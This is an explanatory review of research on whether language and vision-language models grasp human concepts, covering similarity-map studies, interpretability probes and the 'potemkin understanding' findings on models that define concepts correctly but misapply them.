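# How well language and vision models understand human concepts, and where they fail

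## What it means to understand a concept, and how it is tested

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and many current ones also take in images or video. Researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and machine learning study whether these programs understand the concepts people use, such as "promise", "shame" or "cup", or only produce words that fit. The question is hard because a model can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But the lines it then wrote for that scheme did not rhyme, and when asked about them, it answered that they did not. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that no person would give this combination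 of answers. The example raises the question of whether a correct explanation shows that a model understands a concept and, if it doesn't, what would.

### How the models learn

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts these numbers slightly. In post-training, developers train the network further on chosen examples and reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both stages in detail.

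A network acquires representations through training, without anyone writing in a definition of "cup". These are patterns of numbers that stand for a word, an image or an idea. Researchers dispute how much understanding they amount to. A program could in principle predict the next word with some success by counting how often "dog" follows "The best pet is a". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that doing more than counting helps a network predict. Texts refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by its name, by its colour, as a San Francisco landmark and in many languages, and a network that ties all of these to one internal pattern will predict better. We cannot tell from the training goal alone which method a network uses for a given task.

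A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model together. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) instead froze both and trained only a small projector, which gave GLM-5.2, a text-only model, some ability to use images. They also tested the model without the pictures, a control that more studies of vision should run. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% with the pictures and 63.6% without them, where guessing would earn 26.4%. A good score on questions about images can therefore depend much more on the text than on the images. On six single-image tasks from another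 test, BLINK, however, the model's score fell to the level of guessing without the pictures.

### What "concept" and "understanding" mean

A concept lets someone sort, explain and reason about things of one kind. A person with the concept "cup" can tell cups from bowls, explain to a child what a cup is for, and work out what will happen to the tea if the cup cracks. Psychologists' experiments found that people draw on typical features (most birds fly), remembered examples, and rough theories of what makes a thing what it is, rather than the definitions psychologists had once hoped to find. Children use such a theory when they insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look like a cat. A machine might have the typical features right but lack the theory, and a test of typical features alone would not detect this.

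The word "concept" also has narrower uses. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) counts any attribute that a person can make sense of as a concept. Its examples include tense, plurality and sentiment, which are much narrower than "promise". The author's reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* treats "concept" as a theoretical term that allows several definitions. A demanding definition would require working memory, control of attention and some monitoring of one's own thinking, while a less demanding one might require only the ability to combine ideas freely. A yes or no answer to whether models have concepts may therefore reflect the speaker's definition more than the models themselves.

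"Understanding" is used even more loosely. People may mean that a system predicts human judgments, that it can explain the concept, that it can apply the concept to new cases, or that its internal organisation resembles ours. A system can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. GPT-4o, for example, could explain the rhyme scheme but failed to apply it. Similarly, a visitor from abroad may have a good concept of shame and apply it well, but still guess wrongly how ashamed the locals would be of arriving late.

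*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T, so the question becomes "Does S understand T?" S might be language models in general, one trained model, that model with internet access, or the model and the person prompting it as a unit. T might be English syntax, word meanings, or a patient's anxiety. Ability-based accounts define the relation by what the system can do, while model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside, for instance a representation that preserves the target's structure.

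Their example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Because the formula ignores air friction, EQUATION gets 76% of the test items right, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while one who treats the score as indirect evidence will look inside the programs and prefer EQUATION, because it encodes how distance depends on time. An ability theorist can also come to prefer EQUATION by asking about a time that is not in the table. The two scientists agree on every fact about the programs and would keep disagreeing until they noticed that they meant different things by "understanding".

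Chen and colleagues add two requirements that some philosophers impose. The first is that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right kind of contact with the target. This requirement covers grounding, the connection of a word to seeing, touching, moving or feeling what it names. A text-only model has never seen or tasted a strawberry, but many of the people who wrote its training text had, and philosophers disagree over whether this indirect contact is enough. The second requirement is subjective experience, which seems more important for "grief" than for "cup". There is no accepted way to measure subjective experience, so no test of models can currently settle a claim that depends on it.

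*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract posted online in January without peer review, proposes testing AI with the methods scientists use to study what animals, infants and people with brain injuries understand. It also claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, though an abstract can't establish this. If the claim is right, the reasoning behind school exams is less reliable when applied to models. Examiners ask a few questions and infer what else a student understands, which works because the abilities that make up a concept tend to develop together in people.

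### Five families of test

The simplest method is to compare a model's answers with average human ratings. Researchers put a set of items to many people, average the answers, and measure how closely the model's answers follow those averages. An item might read, "From 1 to 7, how rude is it to check a train timetable while a friend describes her father's funeral?" A close match over hundreds of items shows that the model can predict people's average judgments, but not how it does so. A model may come closer to the average than most individuals do, because personal quirks cancel out in an average. A poor match suggests that the model lacks something people share, unless the raters barely agree among themselves, since their disagreement limits how well any system can score (the noise ceiling). *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models' agreement with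 human readers stops at roughly the level two readers reach with each other, while their agreement with other models keeps rising. Two of the paper's four advance predictions failed when tested on further models, so the pattern is not yet secure.

In a define-then-use test, the researcher asks the model to define a concept and continues only if the definition is correct. To test "alibi", the researcher might describe a burglary at nine in the evening and ask whether "I was at my sister's in Leeds until midnight" is an alibi. The model might then have to write another alibi, and change one word so that the original sentence stops being one, such as replacing "midnight" with "seven". Mancoridis and colleagues use the same three tasks: classifying, generating and editing. A pass shows that the model can both explain the concept and use it, at least for the items tried. A failure shows that a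 correct definition is poor evidence that this model can use the concept, though a poorly designed exercise can also produce failures. For example, someone who understands sonnets perfectly may still write a bad line of iambic pentameter.

A third method is to change a familiar question slightly. "A waiter pours coffee into a cup. Where is the coffee?" has an answer that is common in ordinary text. If the question adds that the cup is upside down on its saucer, a model that still answers "in the cup" has probably followed the familiar wording. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the general fault shortcut learning, in which a system relies on surface features, such as the background of a photograph, that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Passing the changed question is evidence that the model isn't just looking up stored answers. The evidence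 is stronger if the model also passes when researchers make changes that should *not* affect the answer, such as replacing a white cup with a blue one, because a model could otherwise pass by treating every oddity as a trick. A failure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people also miss the upturned cup.

Similarity judgments have no correct answers at all. Which is the odd one out: kettle, teapot, toaster? One can put the two tea things together, or the two electrical ones. Thousands of such choices reveal how someone arranges a whole field of concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 judgments on 128 everyday objects from each of 77 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. An algorithm then placed the objects as points in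 a space of 30 dimensions and drew two points closer the more often the model had judged them similar. For people, the researchers had a map built from 4.7 million choices by 12,340 participants. They rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, and computed

R² = 1 − (squared error that remains after the fit) / (total variation in the human map).

A value of 1 would mean that the maps coincide. Studdiford and colleagues chose this method because it gives people and models nearly the same task, whereas nobody knows which internal part of which model to compare with a person. People picked the odd one out, while models picked which of two items was more like a third, and the researchers checked that the two versions give comparable maps.

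A high R² shows that a model arranges concepts much as people do, but not whether the model reasons with that arrangement. If R² is low, the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people sometimes paired "cat" with "meow" where models paired it with "rat", and neither pairing seems wrong, though the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from its few examples. Earlier work summarised in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) raises more doubt about whether models have stable concepts. It found that people's arrangements stayed consistent across cultures, while models' arrangements shifted with the task.

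Researchers can also bypass the model's answers and read its internal representations. To look for the concept of a promise, for example, they might feed the model "I'll be there at six, you have my word" and "I might be there at six", with hundreds of similar pairs in several languages, and search for a pattern of activity that appears with the promises and is absent otherwise. Then they artificially strengthen the pattern and see whether the model starts to treat the casual remark as binding. This last step matters most because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, information that an outsider can decode from a model may play no part in what the model does. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case that passes all three checks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) had a pattern that responded to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, reached its full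 strength only for that bridge, and led the model to describe itself as the bridge when researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum.

Passing such a test shows that the model has an internal pattern for the thing and uses it, but not whether the pattern supports everything a person does with the concept. A failure to find a pattern may be due to the method used to look for it. Lee and colleagues examined how GLM-5.2 processed a photograph of a dog on grass. One common reading method identified the parts of the image that showed the dog as "grass" until the middle layers of the network, while another identified them as "dog" from layer 12 of 78.

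### Comparing scores with people, and with newer models

Most of these scores mean little without a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same test under the same conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. Studies of concepts could report the same details. Chen and colleagues complain that comparisons often measure models against an idealised human who makes no mistakes. How researchers word the question and interpret the answer (elicitation) can also change the model's score.

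*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the models in medical studies lagged behind the newest ones by about four months on average in early 2023 and by about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. The lag in psychology may be shorter or longer, but results on GPT-4o's rhymes describe only that model, and any result is hard to use without the model's name and a date.

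Researchers draw four broad conclusions from the mixture of successes and failures, and many of them hold parts of more than one:

- Models have learned human concepts, or something close to them, from predicting language and images.
- Models can pass the tests that would show understanding in a person and still not understand the concept.
- Models have concepts of their own, which they use, but which divide up or connect the world differently from ours.
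- The tests themselves misstate what models know, sometimes by hiding an ability and sometimes by flattering one.

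## The case that models have learned human concepts

People who argue that models have learned human concepts start from the fact that writing records how people sort things and what they think of them. Sentences about cups, for example, describe people drinking from them, dropping them, washing them and giving them as presents. Someone who had to guess the missing word in millions of such sentences would do better after working out that cups hold liquid, that china breaks, and that a chipped cup makes a bad present. Proponents think a network, too, can predict text well only once it has recovered much of the order that human concepts gave the text. That order should then help the network with tasks it never practised, such as picking the odd one out of three objects or estimating how rude Americans find a phone call in a library.

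The argument that models have learned human concepts doesn't require them to have physical experience of objects. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, appeal to conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, rather than from a link to things in the world. On this theory, "promise" means what it does because of how it connects with trust, debt and breaking one's word. If the theory is right, a text-only model could have the concept by having the right connections. Experiments are needed to show whether training on text produces these connections and whether the model uses them. Text may leave out what people seldom bother to write down, such as colours and textures, and a network may learn how concepts are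 related without using those relations.

*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) was an early test that compared language models with WikiData, a public database of facts. It covered 21 models, from small versions of BERT to an embedding model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The researchers used 16,000 common words to learn a translation between each model's word representations and representations of the same words computed from WikiData, then tested it on 4,000 more words. For the best model, the right word was among the 50 nearest to the translated position more than 60% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Larger models mostly did better than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that language models partly understand language, which is a strong conclusion to draw from agreement with a database. The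 version presented at the NeurIPS conference had a more careful title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*. The models tested are now of historical interest, and later studies compare newer ones with people's own judgments.

### Naming a thing from its description

Xu and colleagues used base models, which have had no post-training. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, and they ran parts of the study on 66 others.

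Researchers gave the models a reverse dictionary task. The prompt lists some descriptions, each followed by the word it describes, and ends with a description that has no word. Given "Earth's natural satellite", the model should answer "moon". The researchers took the numbers that the network computes from the description, and uses to produce the answer, as its representation of the concept. A description suits this purpose better than a single word because "bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and because quite different descriptions of the moon should produce the same representation. On everyday objects, Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24, and further examples barely helped.

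A model might match descriptions to words by recalling memorised dictionary entries, so Xu and colleagues added a misleading example that paired the description they were testing with a false label, such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word. They take this to show that the model infers a concept from its relations to others. A more modest explanation is that the correct examples make the task clear, and the model then gives the word it would have given anyway. Keyword matching alone seems less likely, since scrambling the word order of the descriptions made the answers worse.

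They then asked whether the representations keep the same arrangement when the examples change. For each set of examples, they computed the similarity between every pair of concepts' representations, then correlated these similarities across sets. The similarities from 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with those from a single example and at 0.97 with those from 24. So "cup" should stay closer to "jug" than to "hammer" whichever examples come first. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models' arrangements shift with the task, because only the examples varied here.

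The models' arrangements also became more alike as the models got better. Those that named over 70% of the objects correctly had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from the rest in various ways. Models whose arrangements were closer to that of Llama 3 70B tended to have higher average scores on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83). This is the study's evidence that the arrangement helps with other tasks, but it is indirect, since a stronger model tends to be better at most things and the arrangement could simply be one of them.

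### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

To compare these representations with people's, Xu and colleagues used the THINGS database, which covers 1,854 everyday objects. The map of human representations that later studies use comes from *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). Participants made 4.7 million judgments, each time picking the odd one out of three photographs. These judgments cover about 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so an algorithm has to estimate the rest.

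The algorithm gives each object a score of zero or more on each of 66 dimensions, which turn out to have meanings such as "food-related" or "animal-related". It measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. Take an almond, a satellite and a helicopter, with invented scores. The satellite scores 1 for electronics and 1 for flying, the helicopter 0.5 and 1.5, and the almond 0 on both and 2 for food. The similarity of satellite and helicopter is then 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2, while the almond's similarity to either is 0. The predicted chance that someone picks the almond is

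P(almond) = e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 0.79,

and each of the other two has a chance of about 0.11. Someone who chose blindly would pick the almond one time in three. The algorithm adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

Because people disagree, Hebart and colleagues put the noise ceiling at only about 68%, and their map reaches 64%. But when they repeated a triplet to the same person a little later, that person made the same choice 86% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from stable differences between people, which an average map hides. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o came closest to average human similarity ratings among the models they tried, but its ratings matched any one person's only moderately. No model reproduced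 the variety among people. Their word ratings came from only eight people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Xu and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with two older kinds of word representation. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it. Sense vectors give a separate list to each meaning of a word.

| Test against human judgments | Llama 3 70B | Sense vectors | FastText |
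|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out in THINGS (chance 33.3%, noise ceiling 67.7%) | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into human categories | 90.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% |

The model leads on all three tests, but by very different margins. In the odd-one-out test, it covers about 56% of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling, while sense vectors, a much simpler method, cover about 48%. The text-only model was at a disadvantage in this test because people had judged photographs, and its errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture. Its lead is far larger on word pairs. The rating test measures similarity, which word vectors tend not to distinguish from association. "Cup" and "coffee", for example, are associated but not similar.

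Having a concept also means being able to compare things on whichever feature is relevant. Among animals, a cheetah is near the top of the scale for speed but not for size. Xu and colleagues derived such scales from the model's representations for 52 pairs of a category and a feature, and correlated them with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 exceeded 0.5. Clothing rated by age had the lowest correlation.

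Finally, they used brain scans of three people looking at photographs of THINGS objects. For each small location in the brain, they fitted a linear formula that predicted activity from Llama's representations, then tested it on activity not used in the fitting. The predictions succeeded across much of the visual cortex, especially in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places, and FastText added little to them. In the regions that process an image first, a map built from human similarity judgments explained more of the activity than Llama did. It is surprising that a model trained on text can predict responses to photographs. But a linear formula can succeed when the brain and the model only carry related information, so the result doesn't show that they store a concept in the same form.

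### What the models' choices depend on

Researchers can also ask a model the odd-one-out question directly. Du, Fu and colleagues did this in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). They collected 4.7 million choices from GPT-3.5, given the name and a short description of each object, and the same number from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google vision-language model shown photographs. The algorithm from the human study then produced 66 dimensions from each model's choices. People could easily give a single label to 60 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's, including animals, food and vehicles.

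Of the 66 dimensions found for each model, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. The overlap is considerable, but 35 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 24 of Gemini's had no close human counterpart. The dimensions also correctly predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's own choices on new triplets and 63.4% of Gemini's. These figures show that each model chose in an orderly way, but they don't measure whether it chose as people do.

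Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain activity. The results differed greatly by method, so a claim that a model is "85% human-like" would mean little without saying how it was measured. When they compared patterns of similarity, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as human ones and Gemini's about 85%. When they used the dimensions to predict activity at each location in the brain, GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as human ones and Gemini's nearly matched them.

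Both models date from 2023. In October 2025, Studdiford and colleagues first posted a comparison of 77 open models. They looked at which features of a model go with a human-like map. The best predictor was instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with wider internal layers also matched people better. So did models with more parameters or more training data, but neither feature explained anything further once the analysis included the others. With other features held equal, models trained on images matched people less well, though the sample contained few of them. The main results held when the researchers replaced the objects with 213 emotion words.

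The importance of instruction tuning complicates the argument that models learn human concepts from prediction alone. Tuned models may learn something about human categories from the answers that people write or prefer, or they may already represent those categories and just get better at answering the question. Xu and colleagues found that the internal representations of untuned models matched human judgments well, which fits the second explanation better, though the two studies measured different things. A model's answers can differ from what its internal distances suggest. In a smaller test by Du and colleagues, the choices of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, while the distances inside its image encoder correlated at 0.42.

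In a later revision, Studdiford and colleagues added GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than any in the original set. Some open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite much lower scores on reasoning tests. GPT-5.4 may be an exception, because open models with higher scores on a broad reasoning test tended to match people more closely (a correlation of 0.74). Still, its result is a reason not to assume that the newest models must have the most humanlike concepts.

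### Shared concepts or shared statistics?

Similar maps might only show that two systems have absorbed the same regularities in text. Simply counting which words appear near each other can produce what looks like a grasp of the calendar. Inside language models, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle, with December next to January. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this circle from one fact about text: how often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

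Let P_ij be the chance that words i and j appear close together, and P_i and P_j the chance of meeting each word at all. Simple word-vector methods build their representations from a table whose entries are approximately

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)).

An entry in the table is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. For the twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, because each entry depends only on the gap between the two months. Any table of this form breaks down into sine and cosine waves. The two largest waves place month number m at a point proportional to (cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12), so the twelve months form a circle. Word2vec, a simple method from 2013 that learns only from which words occur together, also produces this circle, though few people would say it has the concept of a month.

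Studdiford and colleagues found something similar for objects. FastText's map matched the human one notably well, although FastText is far smaller than any of the language models they tested.

Those who believe that models have learned human concepts can answer that the statistics have this shape because the world does. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occur together, and the circle remained. They explain this by a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects how often many other words appear. "January" often appears near "snow" and "July" near "beach", and these links are enough to put the months in order. On this view, a model that has thoroughly learned the statistics has learned the seasons, and there is nothing more to know about the order of the months. The argument works well for the order of the months but less well for the whole concept,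 since someone who knows what a month is can also explain why a rent contract mentions one.

Du and colleagues offer a different reply. GPT-3.5 received text, while people and Gemini saw photographs, yet all three produced similar dimensions. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the agreement goes beyond shared patterns in the data. The argument is less convincing because Gemini had also learned from a large amount of human text, and the descriptions given to GPT-3.5 came from sources that people wrote, such as WordNet and Wikipedia.

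Common ways of measuring similarity can also overstate how alike models are. Xu and colleagues connect their results with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) checked the evidence for it by shuffling the items, so that one model's "cup" might be paired with another's "tractor". Any similarity that remains after shuffling is an artifact of the method, and for some common measures it grows as networks get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were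 close neighbours, but not on how close they were.

The same cause could explain part of the convergence that Xu and colleagues saw among models of very different sizes. The comparisons with people's choices are more reliable, because a random guess at the odd one out is right one time in three regardless of the network's width.

Models can also agree on the broad arrangement but disagree about details. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models on ordinary sentences from the web. The similarity tables of two models correlated at about 0.53 overall, but at only about 0.10 when the comparison concentrated on each sentence's nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, but they asked which kind of agreement increases as models improve, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is stronger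 within a given pair. If the result extends to objects, two systems could both separate crockery from vehicles and still disagree about whether a mug is more like a cup or a beaker, which is the kind of question many everyday disputes over concepts are about.

Unlike these two studies, *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) included people, and it found a similar gap between surface and structure. GPT-4's ratings of sentences followed human ratings fairly closely, but its pattern of similarities among the sentences matched people's less well. In the second of two experiments, models' similarity patterns for sarcasm and slang correlated with people's at 0.55 to 0.75, while people's patterns correlated with each other's at 0.75 to 0.85.

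A philosophical objection would remain even if the maps matched perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence cannot show what a representation is *about* without some further criterion, and suggests examining the representation's role in a task. Conceptual role semantics implies a similar requirement, because it defines a concept by its role in thinking as well as its relations to other concepts. Odd-one-out choices and similarity tables measure the relations. Strengthening a model's pattern for "cup", as researchers did with the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, would come closer to testing the role. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use the representations identified in their study when generating ordinary text, and suggest that this may be why models still fail at some tasks that require combining concepts or reasoning with them.

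## The case that models can succeed without understanding

Some researchers go further than Xu and colleagues and argue that a model can pass exams that would prove a person's understanding, yet still not understand. This matters because developers often report their models' scores on exams written for people, such as medical tests or AP exams, which American high school students take for university credit. A student who does well on an AP exam almost certainly understands much of the subject. Whether the same is true of a model depends on how models fail.

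### Why exams work for people

A few exam questions can show whether a pupil understands haikus because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables. All of this person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

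To make this exact, they let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the others. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation that a person might hold, so it includes f\* and all the human misunderstandings. A keystone S is a set of strings, with none to spare, for which

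if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Any person who misunderstands the concept will get at least one keystone question wrong, so a person who answers them all correctly must understand it correctly.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku.

| String | Correct (f\*) | "5-8-5" mistake | "Any three lines" mistake | A model |
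|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poem A, with the pattern 5-7-5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poem B, with the pattern 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poem C, with the pattern 4-7-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The definition is a keystone by itself, because people with either misunderstanding would reject it. Poems A and C together form another keystone, because people with the 5-8-5 mistake wrongly reject A and people who accept any three lines wrongly accept C. Neither poem alone would identify both groups. The model in the last column passes both keystones but still accepts poem B, a combination of answers that nobody in this example could give. Poem B is a potemkin, a question the model gets wrong despite answering the keystone correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues named potemkins after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built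 to impress Catherine the Great.

If F_l is the set of interpretations that models might have, keystones are valid tests of models when F_l = F_h, or even when F_l is only a subset of F_h, since a model could then make only human mistakes. If models can also make other mistakes, a good exam result doesn't rule out those mistakes. The result still predicts performance on more questions of the same kind, so a model that gets 95% of a random sample of AP questions right should get about 95% of another sample right. But people who use a model to teach or give advice mostly ask it other kinds of questions.

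GPT-4o made a mistake of this sort with a real haiku. After it correctly defined the form, including the 5-7-5 pattern, Mancoridis and colleagues gave it a poem to complete. The first line was a blank followed by "man", and the other two lines had seven and five syllables. Any sensible four-syllable phrase would have completed the haiku, but GPT-4o's answer did not. It also stated correctly that two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but when given a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it failed to name a possible length for the missing side, which could be any number between 5 and 9.

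### Defining a concept and then using it

In a paper published in mid-2025, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts to find out how common such failures are. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Twelve concepts were literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme. Nine came from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy.

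The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and the researchers counted errors only on concepts that a model had defined correctly. For classification in literature and game theory, each model judged five true and five false examples of every concept. For the biases, it read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a given bias. The generation task added random constraints, so a model might have to write an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, models had to change something so that it became an example of the concept or stopped being one.

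The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not on the same scale. Someone who guessed would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make guessing equal 1:

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples. (The conference version of the paper prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55, as in the version posted online.)

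The models failed on about 40% of the generating and editing tasks. The failure rate would be only 20% if the researchers had doubled these rates as well, but the detailed results rule that out. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate for generating game theory examples was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which means that it got every one wrong, not half of them. GPT-4o's rate for generating literary examples was 0.25, or three errors in twelve. Doubling an error rate out of twelve can give 0.17 or 0.33 but never 0.25.

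The overall figures also hide large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' rates, and undoing the doubling for classification, gives these shares of wrong answers:

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 27% | 21% | 35% | 28% |
| Generating | 40% | 71% | 16% | 40% |
| Editing | 34% | 42% | 29% | 40% |

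The models were worst at generating examples in game theory and best at generating examples of biases, though they were worst at recognising biases in other people's writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when it generated or edited examples of biases. The generation figures use one response per model and concept, so each model's rate in game theory comes from at most nine answers. For editing, 630 of the 791 graded responses were about game theory, so the overall figure is very close to the game theory figure.

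A definition alone may be too weak a keystone. A teacher, for example, might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by adding up to four classification questions to the keystone, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. They call the gain modest, but the standard is strict, since a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

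### Models as judges of their own answers

A model's wrong answer could come from a stable misunderstanding, such as the belief that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or from conflicting ideas about the same concept. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model to write five examples and five non-examples of every concept. They then showed the model each one in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. Someone who believed in the 5-8-5 pattern would pass this test, because they would write 5-8-5 poems and then accept them as haiku. When a model contradicts itself on this test, it is therefore a sign of conflicting ideas rather than a stable misunderstanding.

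The researchers doubled these scores too. Without the doubling, the nine models in this test (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself in 52% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves in only about 2% of cases.

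Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. This conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet much better than DeepSeek-R1, which almost always accepted its own examples but failed on 39% of the generating tasks and 52% of the editing tasks when others graded it. DeepSeek-R1 may have had stable misunderstandings. Or it may have written simple, correct examples when it could choose them freely, and made mistakes only when the task had constraints. The self-grading test can't distinguish these explanations, because the model was the only judge.

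Another automated test started from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers asked it to write and answer five related questions, and to produce a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The same model then graded the answers, and every unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. In one case, a Claude model correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two people were third cousins. This is right, since the brothers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both, but the model marked the answer wrong when grading it.

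The average potemkin rate on this test was 0.62, so the models gave an unexpected grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and wrong answers that it accepts aren't counted. An unexpected grade shows that the model made at least one error, but not that the error concerned the concept. A model could understand what a cousin is but lose count of the generations, or miss a mistake that it had been told to make subtle.

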